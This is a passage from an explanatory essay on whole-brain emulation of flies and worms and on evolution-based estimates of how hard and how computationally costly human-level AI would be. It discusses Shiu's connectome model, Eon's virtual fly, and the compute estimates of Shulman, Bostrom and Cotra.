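The team checked 164 predictions, and 91% were consistent with the experiments. Without the 106-type test, the figure falls to 84%. The table shows some of the other results.

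| Question | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Do ten cell types known to respond to sugar respond in the model? | 10 of 10 |
| Does switching on each of those ten activate MN9? | 8 of 10 |
| Does silencing each of five types that flies need for the sugar response weaken MN9 by more than 20%? | 3 of 5 |
| Does silencing each of eleven types make flies less likely to extend the proboscis towards water? | 9 of 11 |

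The team checked the model's sugar predictions against earlier experiments, but ran new experiments to test its predictions about water. The predictions about Ir94e neurons, a little-understood group of taste neurons, were more surprising. Previous research suggested that these neurons help to attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model they suppressed MN9. When the team activated them in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar solution. The model also correctly predicted that Ir94e neurons would not block the response to strong sugar, but that bitter-sensing neurons would.

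The model also did well on a separate circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell in this circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, even though the second also has many synapses onto it, and recordings from living flies showed the same. In the model, this happens because the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, though the team had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

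These successes depended on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 simulations when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights at random. The exact value of W mattered much less. Raising it by 30% reduced accuracy from 91% to 88%, and lowering it by 30% reduced accuracy to 85%, after the team adjusted the sensory input to compensate.

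Whether glutamate was treated as excitatory or inhibitory mattered more. This neurotransmitter can have either effect in flies, and about a quarter of the neurons in the map seem to release it. When the team treated it as excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the 106-type test rose from 1% to 16%. The model therefore depends on a rule about glutamate's effect that could not have come from the wiring map.

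Some of the model's failures are also informative. Flies need a cell type called Usnea to respond normally to sugar, but silencing it in the model had little effect. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. They blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides, only in Usnea cells, and the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Another cell type, Phantom, seems to work by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron. This can't have any effect in the model, because its neurons are silent until something drives them, so there is no activity to suppress.

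The results are good evidence that a coarse model can be enough for some fast reflexes. But the team chose circuits whose inputs and outputs were already well understood, and set W using one of them. The model can't simulate learning or hunger, and the team doesn't expect its exact firing rates to be right. They expect it to do poorly on circuits that rely heavily on neuromodulators or constant background inhibition.

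### Training the unknown values

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of tens of thousands of neurons from 64 types that help flies see movement. The model takes its wiring from a connectome and allows neurons and synapses to differ in their properties. The researchers set the unknown properties by training the network to perform a visual task. The trained network could then predict activity in the fly's visual system.

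Unlike using a single value of W, training allows cell types to differ and can find suitable values without anyone measuring them. But there are many more values to find. Shiu and colleagues mention that one model trained this way has 734 free parameters, while theirs has one.

Training on a task also requires modellers to know what the circuit is for. They can meet this requirement for cells that detect movement, which biologists have studied for decades, but nobody can write down a precise task for every part of a fly's brain, let alone a human one. The method fills gaps in the measurements with knowledge of a circuit's function, which emulation was supposed not to need.

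### Eon's embodied fly

Philip Shiu later became head of engineering at Eon Systems, the San Francisco startup that announced an embodied fly emulation in March 2026. In Eon's video, a virtual fly finds its way to food, stops to groom when virtual dust builds up on it, and then eats. The Decoder reports that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

A few days after the announcement, Eon Systems explained how the fly works in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is Shiu's 2024 model, the visual system is Lappalainen's, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a published physics-based model with 87 joints. The program runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, passes its output to the body, runs the body for 15 milliseconds, and sends the new sensory input back to the brain.

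Eon's fly can't walk using its model neurons alone. In a real fly, over 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, which organises the movements of the legs. Eon reads the activity of a few of these neurons in its model and uses it to steer a separate walking program, which others had already trained to imitate real flies. Two neuron types control turning, for example, and another controls speed. The company compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

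Eon Systems' engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and they admit that these choices are somewhat arbitrary. The visual system runs, but they call its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. They also say the work doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

On this account, the model isn't an emulation of a fly, though parts of it come closer than others. In the model, sugar triggers feeding through neurons and connections that exist in real flies, and experiments support many of the steps. But the leg movements come from a program that isn't based on a fly's nerve cord. Viewers of the video can't tell which movements have a biological basis.

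### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Within about two weeks, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington had posted a deliberately absurd rival, *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. Random connections carried the fly's sensations to the worm's sensory neurons, and an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The team trained this network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many variations and keeps those that score higher. The score depended on how closely the legs' movements matched those of real flies.

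The team left the worm's wiring unchanged and trained only a network connecting its motor neurons to the legs of a virtual fly. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs and their wiring did not evolve to control any. The team concluded that a model can copy an animal's behaviour very well without containing any of the biology that produces it.

Srinivas Turaga, one of Lappalainen's co-authors, similarly told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network attached to the body of Eon's fly in the same way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying Eon's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

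The sphinx has weaknesses as an experiment. Some of the three sets of reviewers who commented on it for the journal *eLife* pointed out that crawling and walking are both rhythmic. The worm's circuits might have contributed a useful rhythm, in which case the result is less meaningless than its creators claim. One set of reviewers asked the team to replace the worm's wiring with a shuffled or random network and see whether the fly still walked. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the worm's wiring contributed to the walking.

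Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the equivalent comparison with a fly's wiring in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They trained a network with the connections of a real fly brain to control a virtual fly's body. They gave the same training to a rearranged version, in which each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs but connected to different neurons. They also trained a completely random network and an ordinary artificial neural network. The table shows each network's average error in direction, in degrees.

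| Network | Slow, straight walking | Fast, sharp turning |
|---|---|---|
| Real fly wiring | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Rearranged wiring | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random wiring | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary neural network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

The real wiring performed best and learned faster, which suggests that a fly's wiring suits its body. But the error in walking straight was less than three degrees larger with the rearranged wiring, so a video of a walking fly would be poor evidence that its brain had the right connections.

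The training could also hide biological mistakes. Jin and colleagues trained a set of values for every neuron and the networks that carried information into and out of the brain. All the sensory neurons received the same summary of what the body sensed, so the model did not distinguish touch neurons from taste neurons. The team also treated glutamate as excitatory, the assumption that damaged Shiu's feeding model. Their fly walked well anyway, presumably because the trained parts could compensate.

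### Flies that play computer games

The videos that spread after the release of the male fly map in September 2026 used similar shortcuts. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Tulsa, made a simulated fly play the shooting game Doom. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) explains that Wormuth fed each frame of the game into the fly's sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to trigger the controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two cells that release dopamine, a neuromodulator involved in learning. Another programmer connected the fly to Super Mario 64, and it made Mario run into walls.

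Leong thinks such demonstrations confirm the map's practical value. Wormuth was more modest in a New York Times report that ran in Business Standard as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026). He said his fly had killed an enemy, but he didn't think it had learned that this was the way to win. The same report describes a developer who got a fly to parallel park a car after hundreds of failed attempts.

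Mineault examined how some of these demonstrations worked. The creator of a fly that played Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music, said it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. The fly made little use of what it saw. Other developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths during training. Mineault enjoyed these projects but noted that the connectome was irrelevant to how they worked. He considers a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

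The male map should make that problem easier, because it includes the nerve cord. Modellers can now follow a command from the brain to the motor neurons that move the legs, which was impossible with the map Eon used. They still have to work out how each motor neuron's activity turns into muscle force.

### Better tests than behaviour

Copying an animal's behaviour is weak evidence of emulation because many different mechanisms can produce the same movements. Walking is also repetitive, and the reviewers of the sphinx noted that copying a short stretch of it may not be a difficult computation. One reviewer asked how Brunton's team would have known that their model was bad if they had used a fly's brain instead of a worm's, and they could not have known it from the way the model walked.

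One test is whether the model predicts the activity of neurons in situations that its builders did not use to fit it. This is harder than copying movements, because the model has to get thousands of internal signals right. But good predictions aren't enough on their own. Simeon's networks could predict a worm's brain activity for several seconds without containing any of its wiring.

Silencing or stimulating particular neurons is a better test than recording alone of whether a model has the right causes. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together and supply neuron C with a combined 10 units of excitatory input. A model in which A supplies 9 units and B supplies 1 will predict C's activity perfectly, and so will a model in which they supply 5 each. More recording won't separate the two models as long as A and B keep firing together. But if a researcher silences A, the first model predicts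 that C's input will fall to 1 unit, and the second predicts that it will fall to 5.

Shiu's model did well on this kind of test. The sphinx couldn't be tested this way, because no neuron in a worm corresponds to a particular neuron in a fly. Another check is to compare a model with versions that have rearranged wiring. If those versions also pass a test, passing it doesn't show that the wiring is right.

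The same example shows why it is hard to say how many recordings would determine a connectome-based model. The number depends on how many unknown values the model has and whether the recordings can separate them. If each of the 166,700 neurons in the male fly had five properties of its own, a modeller would have to find 833,500 values. If all neurons of the same type shared the same properties, the 11,710 types would need only 58,550. The connectome also rules out most possible connections in advance, a constraint that Simeon's networks lacked.

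Shared inputs are a problem even when the number of unknowns is small, because an unrecorded neuron that drives two others can make it look as if one of them drives the other. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes combining the wiring map with experiments that disturb particular neurons to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the others. The method should give correct estimates even when some shared inputs are hidden. In a simple model based on the connectome, the paper's authors found that the fly's brain activity breaks down into small groups of neurons, and that each group has little effect on the rest. If real brains work this way, researchers could study one group at a time, but the authors say that only further experiments can establish how far signals actually spread.

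### Missing measurements or missing theory

One possible explanation for the worm models' shortcomings is that researchers haven't measured enough. Zanichelli and colleagues mostly take this view. They describe brain models as severely short of data, and point out that worm researchers have collected measurements in separate laboratories and incompatible formats, without a coordinated plan to fill the gaps. If they are right, the models have disappointed for forty years because people have spent too little on the right experiments.

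On the other reading, researchers don't know which measurements they need. One set of reviewers of *The digital sphinx* wrote that it is generally unclear which biological quantities to measure and how finely. They doubted that adding detail to models would automatically lead to working simulations or a deeper understanding. They cited the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate rodent brain tissue in great detail, which they considered a failure. They also mentioned Eve Marder's research on small circuits. As with models of single neurons, more than one combination of properties can make these circuits work, so an average of measurements from many animals might describe a circuit that doesn't.

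The worm is strong evidence for the second reading. A team that set out in 1986 to measure the strength of every synapse on the map would have spent years and still missed the neuropeptides, which carry signals outside the synapses. But the knowledge that such signals matter is theory about component models, not a theory of cognition.

The fly results support the first reading to some extent. Shiu and colleagues left out almost everything a biologist might have considered important, and their model still predicted the effects of silencing and stimulating cells it had never been fitted to. When it failed on Usnea, they guessed the reason and supported the guess with a single experiment. Progress would look like this if researchers already knew the main types of mechanism and only had to find out where each one operates. But feeding and grooming reflexes may be unusually easy to model, because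 they are fast and don't require the fly to remember anything.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how many more surprises like neuropeptides remain. If there are only a few, measuring the known mechanisms more thoroughly should make models steadily better at predicting the effects of disturbing a brain, but if there are many, the improvement should stall until somebody discovers what is missing. The worm is the easiest animal to test this in. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically disturbing its neurons, measuring how each one turns inputs into outputs, and using the results to simulate everything the worm does. They expected the experiments to take thousands of hours. When Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the proposal two years later, it had no public budget.

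## Evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty of intelligence

The evolutionary argument does not depend on measuring synapses or finding the chemical signals missing from a wiring map. Chalmers inferred a forecast directly from evolution's success. Shulman and Bostrom broke that inference into smaller steps and found that it contained two different arguments.

### Two versions of the argument

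| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same |
| Premise 2 | If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce. | The same |
| Premise 3 | If it is non-hard for evolution, building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection that a non-hard evolutionary process involved. |
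| Premise 4 | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long. | |
| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long. | Before long, genetic algorithms will match some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence. |

A genetic algorithm is a program that generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and makes new candidates by varying and combining the best ones. "Non-hard" means roughly that evolution would usually succeed again in similar conditions. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a smooth path of improvements from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, which evolution would follow on most planets with life. If human intelligence was a fluke, the second premise is false and both versions fail. We can assume for now that it wasn't.

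The two versions of the argument differ in how engineers would benefit from evolution's success. According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers will soon have enough computing power to run as many trials as evolution did. The argument from problem difficulty is that since blind trial and error produced intelligence, building it can't be very hard for engineers, who have tools and can plan.

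Shulman and Bostrom doubt that engineers will have enough computing power to repeat evolution's search. By their estimate, even another century of progress in computing at the historical rate would not be enough for a straightforward simulation, and they could not say how much less computing power a cleverer search would need. They therefore rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty. Because that argument doesn't include a figure for computing power, it is harder both to refute and to support.

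The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on an unstated premise, that the same amount of selection would achieve as much in a computer as it did in nature. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to a program or an artificial neural network, whereas natural selection worked on DNA inside living cells. If programs respond worse to random changes than living things do, a computer could carry out as much selection as evolution did and still produce nothing intelligent.

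### From evolution to engineers

Shulman and Bostrom warn that the third premise of the argument from problem difficulty needs support from outside the argument. A simple model shows why. Let D be the number of trials that evolution needs to find intelligence, S the factor by which engineers' understanding reduces that number, and C the number of trials they can afford. The engineers succeed if:

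D / S ≤ C

The history of life is evidence about D, but it does not reveal S or C. Suppose, for illustration, that D is 10^30 and C is 10^20. The engineers' understanding would then have to eliminate all but one in ten billion of the trials, and the history of life cannot show whether it would.

Evidence for a large S has to come from engineers' record on similar problems, but if that record is good enough, the evolutionary argument becomes unnecessary. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone with enough faith in AI researchers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution. Progress in AI since 2012 is the right kind of evidence for a large S, but stronger evidence of this kind also makes the appeal to evolution less necessary.

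Engineers have sometimes done far better than evolution. Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as fairly hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern humans. He accepts that engineers' advantage may vary from problem to problem, but still counts evolution's success as evidence.

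Some of an animal's abilities are much harder for engineers to match than others. Aircraft fly faster than any bird, but nobody has built one that feeds itself and grows from an egg. Evolution has several times produced flying animals that feed themselves and reproduce. If intelligence is like flying fast, evolution's success is a good reason to expect engineers to succeed too. If it is more like growing from an egg, the third premise could be false even though the second is true.

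In response to Chalmers's paper, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that evolution may have depended on more complexity than anyone could reproduce artificially in the time available. Chalmers conceded in his reply that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than a brain does. But he argued that engineers only need a process that resembles evolution in the relevant ways, and that this process could take a completely different route. He had no decisive argument that such a process would be simple enough, though he said he would be surprised if it weren't.

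Shulman and Bostrom granted the fourth premise, that engineers will solve the problem before too long if it isn't extremely difficult. The philosopher David Thorstad gives some reasons for caution in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), where he argues that research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence, and he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach the human level. He also allows that falling productivity may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His evidence therefore casts doubt on "before too long" only if human-level AI is still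 many discoveries away.

### Where engineers have the advantage

Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Cells had to evolve ways of getting energy from food before any animal could think, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that such molecular evolution may account for a large part of the selection on Earth. Engineers don't have to repeat this work, because computers can run on mains electricity. Hosts and parasites also keep evolving new defences and attacks against each other, and this can go on indefinitely without making either more intelligent.

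Even when intelligence is useful, selection may not favour it. A better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, and learning faster does little for a mouse that a predator kills young. Engineers, by contrast, can score their candidates on intelligence alone. They can also make the tests harder gradually, so that each slight improvement earns a better score.

Natural selection can get stuck because it works against changes that make an animal worse off now, even if they would lead to a benefit later. The nerve fibres in a vertebrate's eye run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. In an octopus's eye, the fibres run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot. A vertebrate with a half-rearranged eye would presumably see worse than its parents, so selection has never made the change. An engineer who notices a flaw like this can start the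 design again.

In evolution, the same lethal mutations also occur again and again, and natural selection can't use the fact that some mutations have similar effects to avoid trying them all. A program could record the changes that failed and look for patterns in them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that such insights help. In *What is Thought?* (2004), the physicist and computer scientist Eric Baum describes a system called Hayek, which evolved programs from random code until they could solve certain classes of difficult planning problem. Baum says this worked because he and his colleagues had analysed the dynamics of evolution and found ways to speed it up greatly. Solving planning problems requires much less than general intelligence, so the experiments show that S can be larger than 1 but not that it can be large enough.

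### What natural selection had for free

Natural selection took place in a physical world that already existed, but an engineer who wants to evolve intelligence in a computer has to simulate an environment as well as the creatures in it. Simulating the physical world down to its smallest particles would take an impossible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom consider putting simulated brains into robots instead, but robots are limited to the speed of ordinary physical events, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

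They doubt that engineers need anything so realistic. AI programs already worked in abstract settings such as games and mathematical proofs, and an artificial world designed to reward reasoning might be a better place to evolve intelligence than a savannah. This seems plausible, but nobody knows how simple the world could be. If it were too simple, the programs might become very good at tasks within it without learning anything useful elsewhere.

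Evolution also tested enormous numbers of creatures at the same time. Shulman's slides present this as evolution's main strength, since large populations and many generations let random mutations reach every nearby improvement. Engineers have less time and fewer resources, and have to make up for it with theory and planning.

DNA may give evolution another advantage, because living cells can turn a small genetic change into a large, coordinated change in the body. Joe Palermo's review of Baum's book, *Book Review* (2020), quotes Baum's example of the gene *ey*, which in effect means "build an eye here". Once such genes existed, evolution could move or resize whole organs instead of changing the body one protein at a time. Baum compares this to searching through combinations of meaningful commands. He also thinks that sex speeds up evolution, and that evolution favours such mechanisms because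 lineages that adapt quickly tend to survive.

If Baum is right, evolution became better at searching over time, which complicates the claim that engineers can ignore everything that happened before brains existed. They don't need to reinvent metabolism, but they may need something as good as the genetic control system that evolved alongside it, which Baum says took evolution billions of years to find. Engineers might be able to copy that system now that biologists have described it, but *Complex computation from developmental priors*, a 2023 paper, reports that artificial evolution had not yet systematically discovered powerful neural network designs, as natural evolution had.

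Engineers can avoid a lot of evolution's waste, but nobody knows how much this would save, or how much of the saving they would use up building a good enough environment and genetic code. The third premise is plausible to someone who already expects understanding to beat blind search by a wide margin, but the evolutionary record is not enough to convince anyone else.

### What fits in a genome

Evolution also provides a different kind of bound, on the size of the design for a human brain instead of the effort needed to find it. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published *The complete sequence of a human genome*, with 3.055 billion base pairs, the pairs of chemical letters that make up DNA. It did not include the Y chromosome, which brings the total to about 3.1 billion. There are four possible letters at each position, so each takes two bits to record:

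3.1 × 10^9 × 2 ÷ 8 = 775 million bytes

One copy of the human genome holds 775 megabytes of information, roughly the capacity of a compact disc. Everybody inherits two copies, one from each parent, but they are so similar that the second adds little information. The genetic instructions for building a brain have to fit into this space along with those for the rest of the body.

The instructions are probably much shorter. According to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*, 53.9% of the sequence consists of repeated elements. If these contribute nothing to the design of the brain, about 350 megabytes remain. Baum estimated that the genome contains only about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, of useful information.

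*A critique of pure learning* points out that a worm's genome could contain a complete list of the connections in its brain. Nine bits are enough to identify one of the worm's 302 neurons, so 18 bits can record which two neurons a synapse connects, and a list of about 7,000 synapses takes up 16 kilobytes. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, which can hold 25 megabytes.

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. *Lost in translation* gives a common estimate of 10^14 bits for the human brain, based on one bit per synapse, and the genome can hold only about one 17,000th of that. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a description of the finished one. A rule such as "connect each neuron in this layer to its ten nearest neighbours in the next" is the same length whether it applies to a thousand neurons or a billion. *Constructive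 connectomics* proposes how growth could produce more complicated patterns. As cells divide, related cells come to have similar patterns of gene activity, and growing nerve fibres could use the differences between families of cells as a map.

Artificial neural networks offer some evidence that short rules can produce useful circuits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) compressed the connections of several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. Networks rebuilt from the compressed versions could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. This shows that a small "genome" can store a skill, but it provides little evidence about how hard the skill is to find.

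A short design can take a very long search to find. Five digits are enough to describe the burglar's key, but he had to spoil 40,000 blanks to find it. The size of the genome rules out the idea that engineers must specify trillions of connections by hand, but the right 10 megabytes could still be almost impossible to find.

### Cells, learning and the size bound

Some biologists object that DNA on its own is not a complete set of instructions. *Biophysics and systems biology* argues that much of the logic of living things lies outside DNA, which is more like a database than a program. *More on how and why* points out that cells need proteins to read the genes that code for proteins. The state of the cell also helps determine how it reads them. On this view, counting the letters in the genome is like measuring the length of a recipe that says "make a white sauce" while ignoring what the cook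 already knows.

One reply, based on *Sequences and consequences*, is that organisms pass on a description of themselves written in DNA, not the finished organism, and development has to work from that description. The proteins that read a child's first genes are in the mother's egg, but her cells made them using her own DNA. Much of this machinery also exists in animals with very simple brains, so it is unlikely to contain much information specific to human intelligence.

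The reply only partly answers the objection. A fertilised egg also contains membranes and chemical marks on its DNA, and a strict limit on what a child inherits would have to include them. *Constructive connectomics* sets the limit at the information capacity of the fertilised egg, which is safer than setting it at 775 megabytes. An engineer who wanted to grow a simulated brain from a genome would also need a model of the cells that read it, and that model could be very long. So the size of the genome limits how much information evolution can have stored in DNA, but a computer program of the same length might not be able to do the same job.

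Learning raises a separate problem, because an adult brain contains much that was never in the genome, such as a knowledge of French. *Lost in translation* concludes that genes cannot fix much of the brain's working structure identically in everyone. The raw count of synapses probably exaggerates this limit, because simple rules can specify many connections at once. Evolution did not have to design whatever the genome leaves out, so the size bound still holds despite the gap between genes and synapses. But the bound applies only to the starting design, and engineers would still have to provide the experience that turns it into an intelligent adult.

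### What Baum thought evolution had stored

Baum drew a pessimistic conclusion from the genome's small size. He argued that evolution had compressed the results of a vast search into a short program in DNA, and that this program lets people learn quickly by restricting them to possibilities that make sense. On his account, a child learning to talk is mostly attaching labels to concepts that its genes have already prepared it to form. He pointed out that groups of children, unlike groups of adults, can create a new language from their parents' simplified speech.

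The length of the program also shows that evolution cannot have searched by brute force. Trying every program of up to 100 bits would take about 10^30 trials (Palermo quotes a figure of 10^33, which seems to be a mistake). Baum guessed that about 10^35 creatures had lived in the course of the search that led to humans, so evolution could barely have found a program of 100 bits this way, let alone 80 million. But suppose a better method could find a good n-bit program after only n^4 trials. For 80 million bits, that would be:

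(8 × 10^7)^4 ≈ 4 × 10^31

This is fewer than Baum's number of creatures. The fourth power is only an assumption, but gradual improvement could plausibly be this efficient, because each small change is tested in a design that already works. Palermo notes that the comparison with programming is loose. Evolution had no fixed target, and nobody can say whether a human or an ant is the fitter organism.

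Baum concluded that building general AI would be much harder than most authors believed, because evolution had done most of the computation. The physicist Steve Hsu agreed in *Eric Baum* (2009). He complained that most people who compare brains and computers consider only the computation needed to simulate a brain, not the computation it took to evolve one. He guessed that the best hope was to copy the brain as far as possible. He also pointed out that a short description may be useless in practice. All of physics might reduce to a few equations, but nobody could design a jet aircraft by solving them for every particle.

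The computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *Yes we think, but not like a machine does* (2004), disputed Baum's starting point that the mind is like a computer program. The size bound can still hold if Hoare is right, since it depends only on how much DNA can store. Baum's pessimism is more open to challenge, because it assumes that people can learn quickly only with help from a program that evolution found through a vast search. If a simpler design could learn the same things from more experience, engineers might not need most of what evolution stored.

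Baum's own account of chimpanzees suggests that this is partly true. He thought humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees largely because they can pass on useful ideas through speech, so each generation can build on the last. If so, much of what separates humans from chimpanzees is in human culture, which engineers can study directly. Engineers would still need a system that can absorb that culture, and on Baum's account evolution had done most of the work of making one before humans appeared.

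### A cap without a date

If every premise holds, finding a design for intelligence takes no more search than evolution carried out, and the inherited part of the design would fit on a compact disc. These conclusions rule out the view that people could never set up a physical process that produces human intelligence.

The evolutionary arguments don't establish when anyone will succeed. Knowing that a town is at most 1,000 kilometres away isn't enough to work out when a traveller will arrive without also knowing her speed and whether she has set out. Both versions end with "before long", but that timing comes from premises about the pace of engineering and computing, and evolution is not evidence for either. Chalmers, who was thinking in centuries, decided after reading his critics that the evolutionary argument should be secondary to the argument from emulation.

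## How much computation evolution used

To repeat evolution's search on a computer, engineers would need to know how big that search was. Nobody can count the creatures that natural selection has tested, so Shulman and Bostrom estimated how many neurons are alive at any one time and how much computation it would take to simulate that many neurons for a billion years.

### From insects to neurons

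The world contains about 10^19 insects and around 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms. Shulman and Bostrom left out the single-celled organisms, which have no neurons, because they thought the key ideas for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems. They counted neurons instead of animals because most of the search's computation goes into testing each candidate, which means simulating its brain as it develops, learns and thinks.

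A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately erred on the high side and gave every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly:

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons

They multiplied this by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and small sea creatures, which gave 10^25 neurons. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, so humans had less than a ten-millionth of the total.

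Insects dominate the estimate even though they are not our ancestors. The estimate includes them because someone rerunning evolution from the first nervous systems would not know which branch would produce intelligence, and would have to simulate them all. Our ancestors also ate insects and competed with other animals, so those animals were part of the conditions under which human brains evolved.

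### The sum and a mistake in it

To replay a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life. If each neuron takes c FLOP/s to simulate in real time, the computer needs:

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × c = 10^34 × c FLOP/s

The value of c depends on the level of detail, as it does for emulating a brain. The table uses Shulman and Bostrom's figures. Its last column gives the total computation, which is the computing rate multiplied by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year. A replay that took a century would need the same total.

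| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year replay | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons modelled together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Extremely simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The computing rates therefore range from 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom give 10^31 to 10^44. Their upper figure matches their inputs, but their lower figure is a thousand times too small, since it would require a neuron model that performs one operation every 1,000 seconds. They may have started from 10^34 and subtracted three orders of magnitude for the coarser models, forgetting that a simple neuron model takes 1,000 FLOP/s. Their range appears twice, uncorrected, in the copy on Bostrom's website.

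The mistake makes the coarsest models look more feasible than they are. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would add 15 orders of magnitude and bring a supercomputer to roughly 10^31 FLOP/s. That would be almost enough for the coarsest model if the printed figure were right, but by the corrected figure it is a thousand times too slow for that model and a million times too slow for the simplest models of individual neurons.

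### Cotra's estimate

The other well-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. One of her six hypotheses, the evolution anchor, is that training would take about as much computation as all animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans.

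Cotra assumed that the average animal over this period was about as simple as a nematode, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. She put the number alive at any time at 10^21 and supposed that each nervous system performs 10,000 FLOP/s. Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

This is about 3,000 times less than Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give with the simplest neurons. A nematode like *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so we can work out where the difference comes from.

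| | Shulman and Bostrom, simplest neurons | Cotra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | 33 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000 | 33 | 30 |
| Seconds simulated | 3.2 × 10^16 | 10^16 | 3 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^44 | 10^41 | About 3,000 |

Cotra's estimate of 10,000 FLOP/s for a worm with about 7,500 synapses is roughly one operation per synapse per second. A fruit fly has 125 million mapped connections, so at the same rate 10^19 flies would perform about 10^27 FLOP/s, a hundred times as much as all the nematodes. That would raise the total to 10^43 FLOP, which is probably too high because most insects have smaller brains than a fruit fly. But even with a few thousand neurons each, insects would perform more computation than the nematodes, so Cotra's figure looks somewhat low on her own assumptions.

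Cotra gave other reasons why the estimate might be too low. It ignores the evolution of whatever came before true neurons, and for an animal with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. The estimate might also be too high, because an animal's population depends on how many its surroundings can support, and she thought real populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. She kept 10^41 as her central figure and spread probability widely towards lower values. She thought there was about a 10% chance that training with the methods of 2020 would need more computation than this hypothesis predicted, and said that 25% would also be defensible.

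### A limit from sunlight

Ege Erdil, another critic of the anchor, started from energy instead of neurons. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) explains his method. Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, almost all from the Sun. Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith used to limit the computation in a single brain, implies that this energy could erase at most about 10^47 bits a year at a temperature close to absolute zero.

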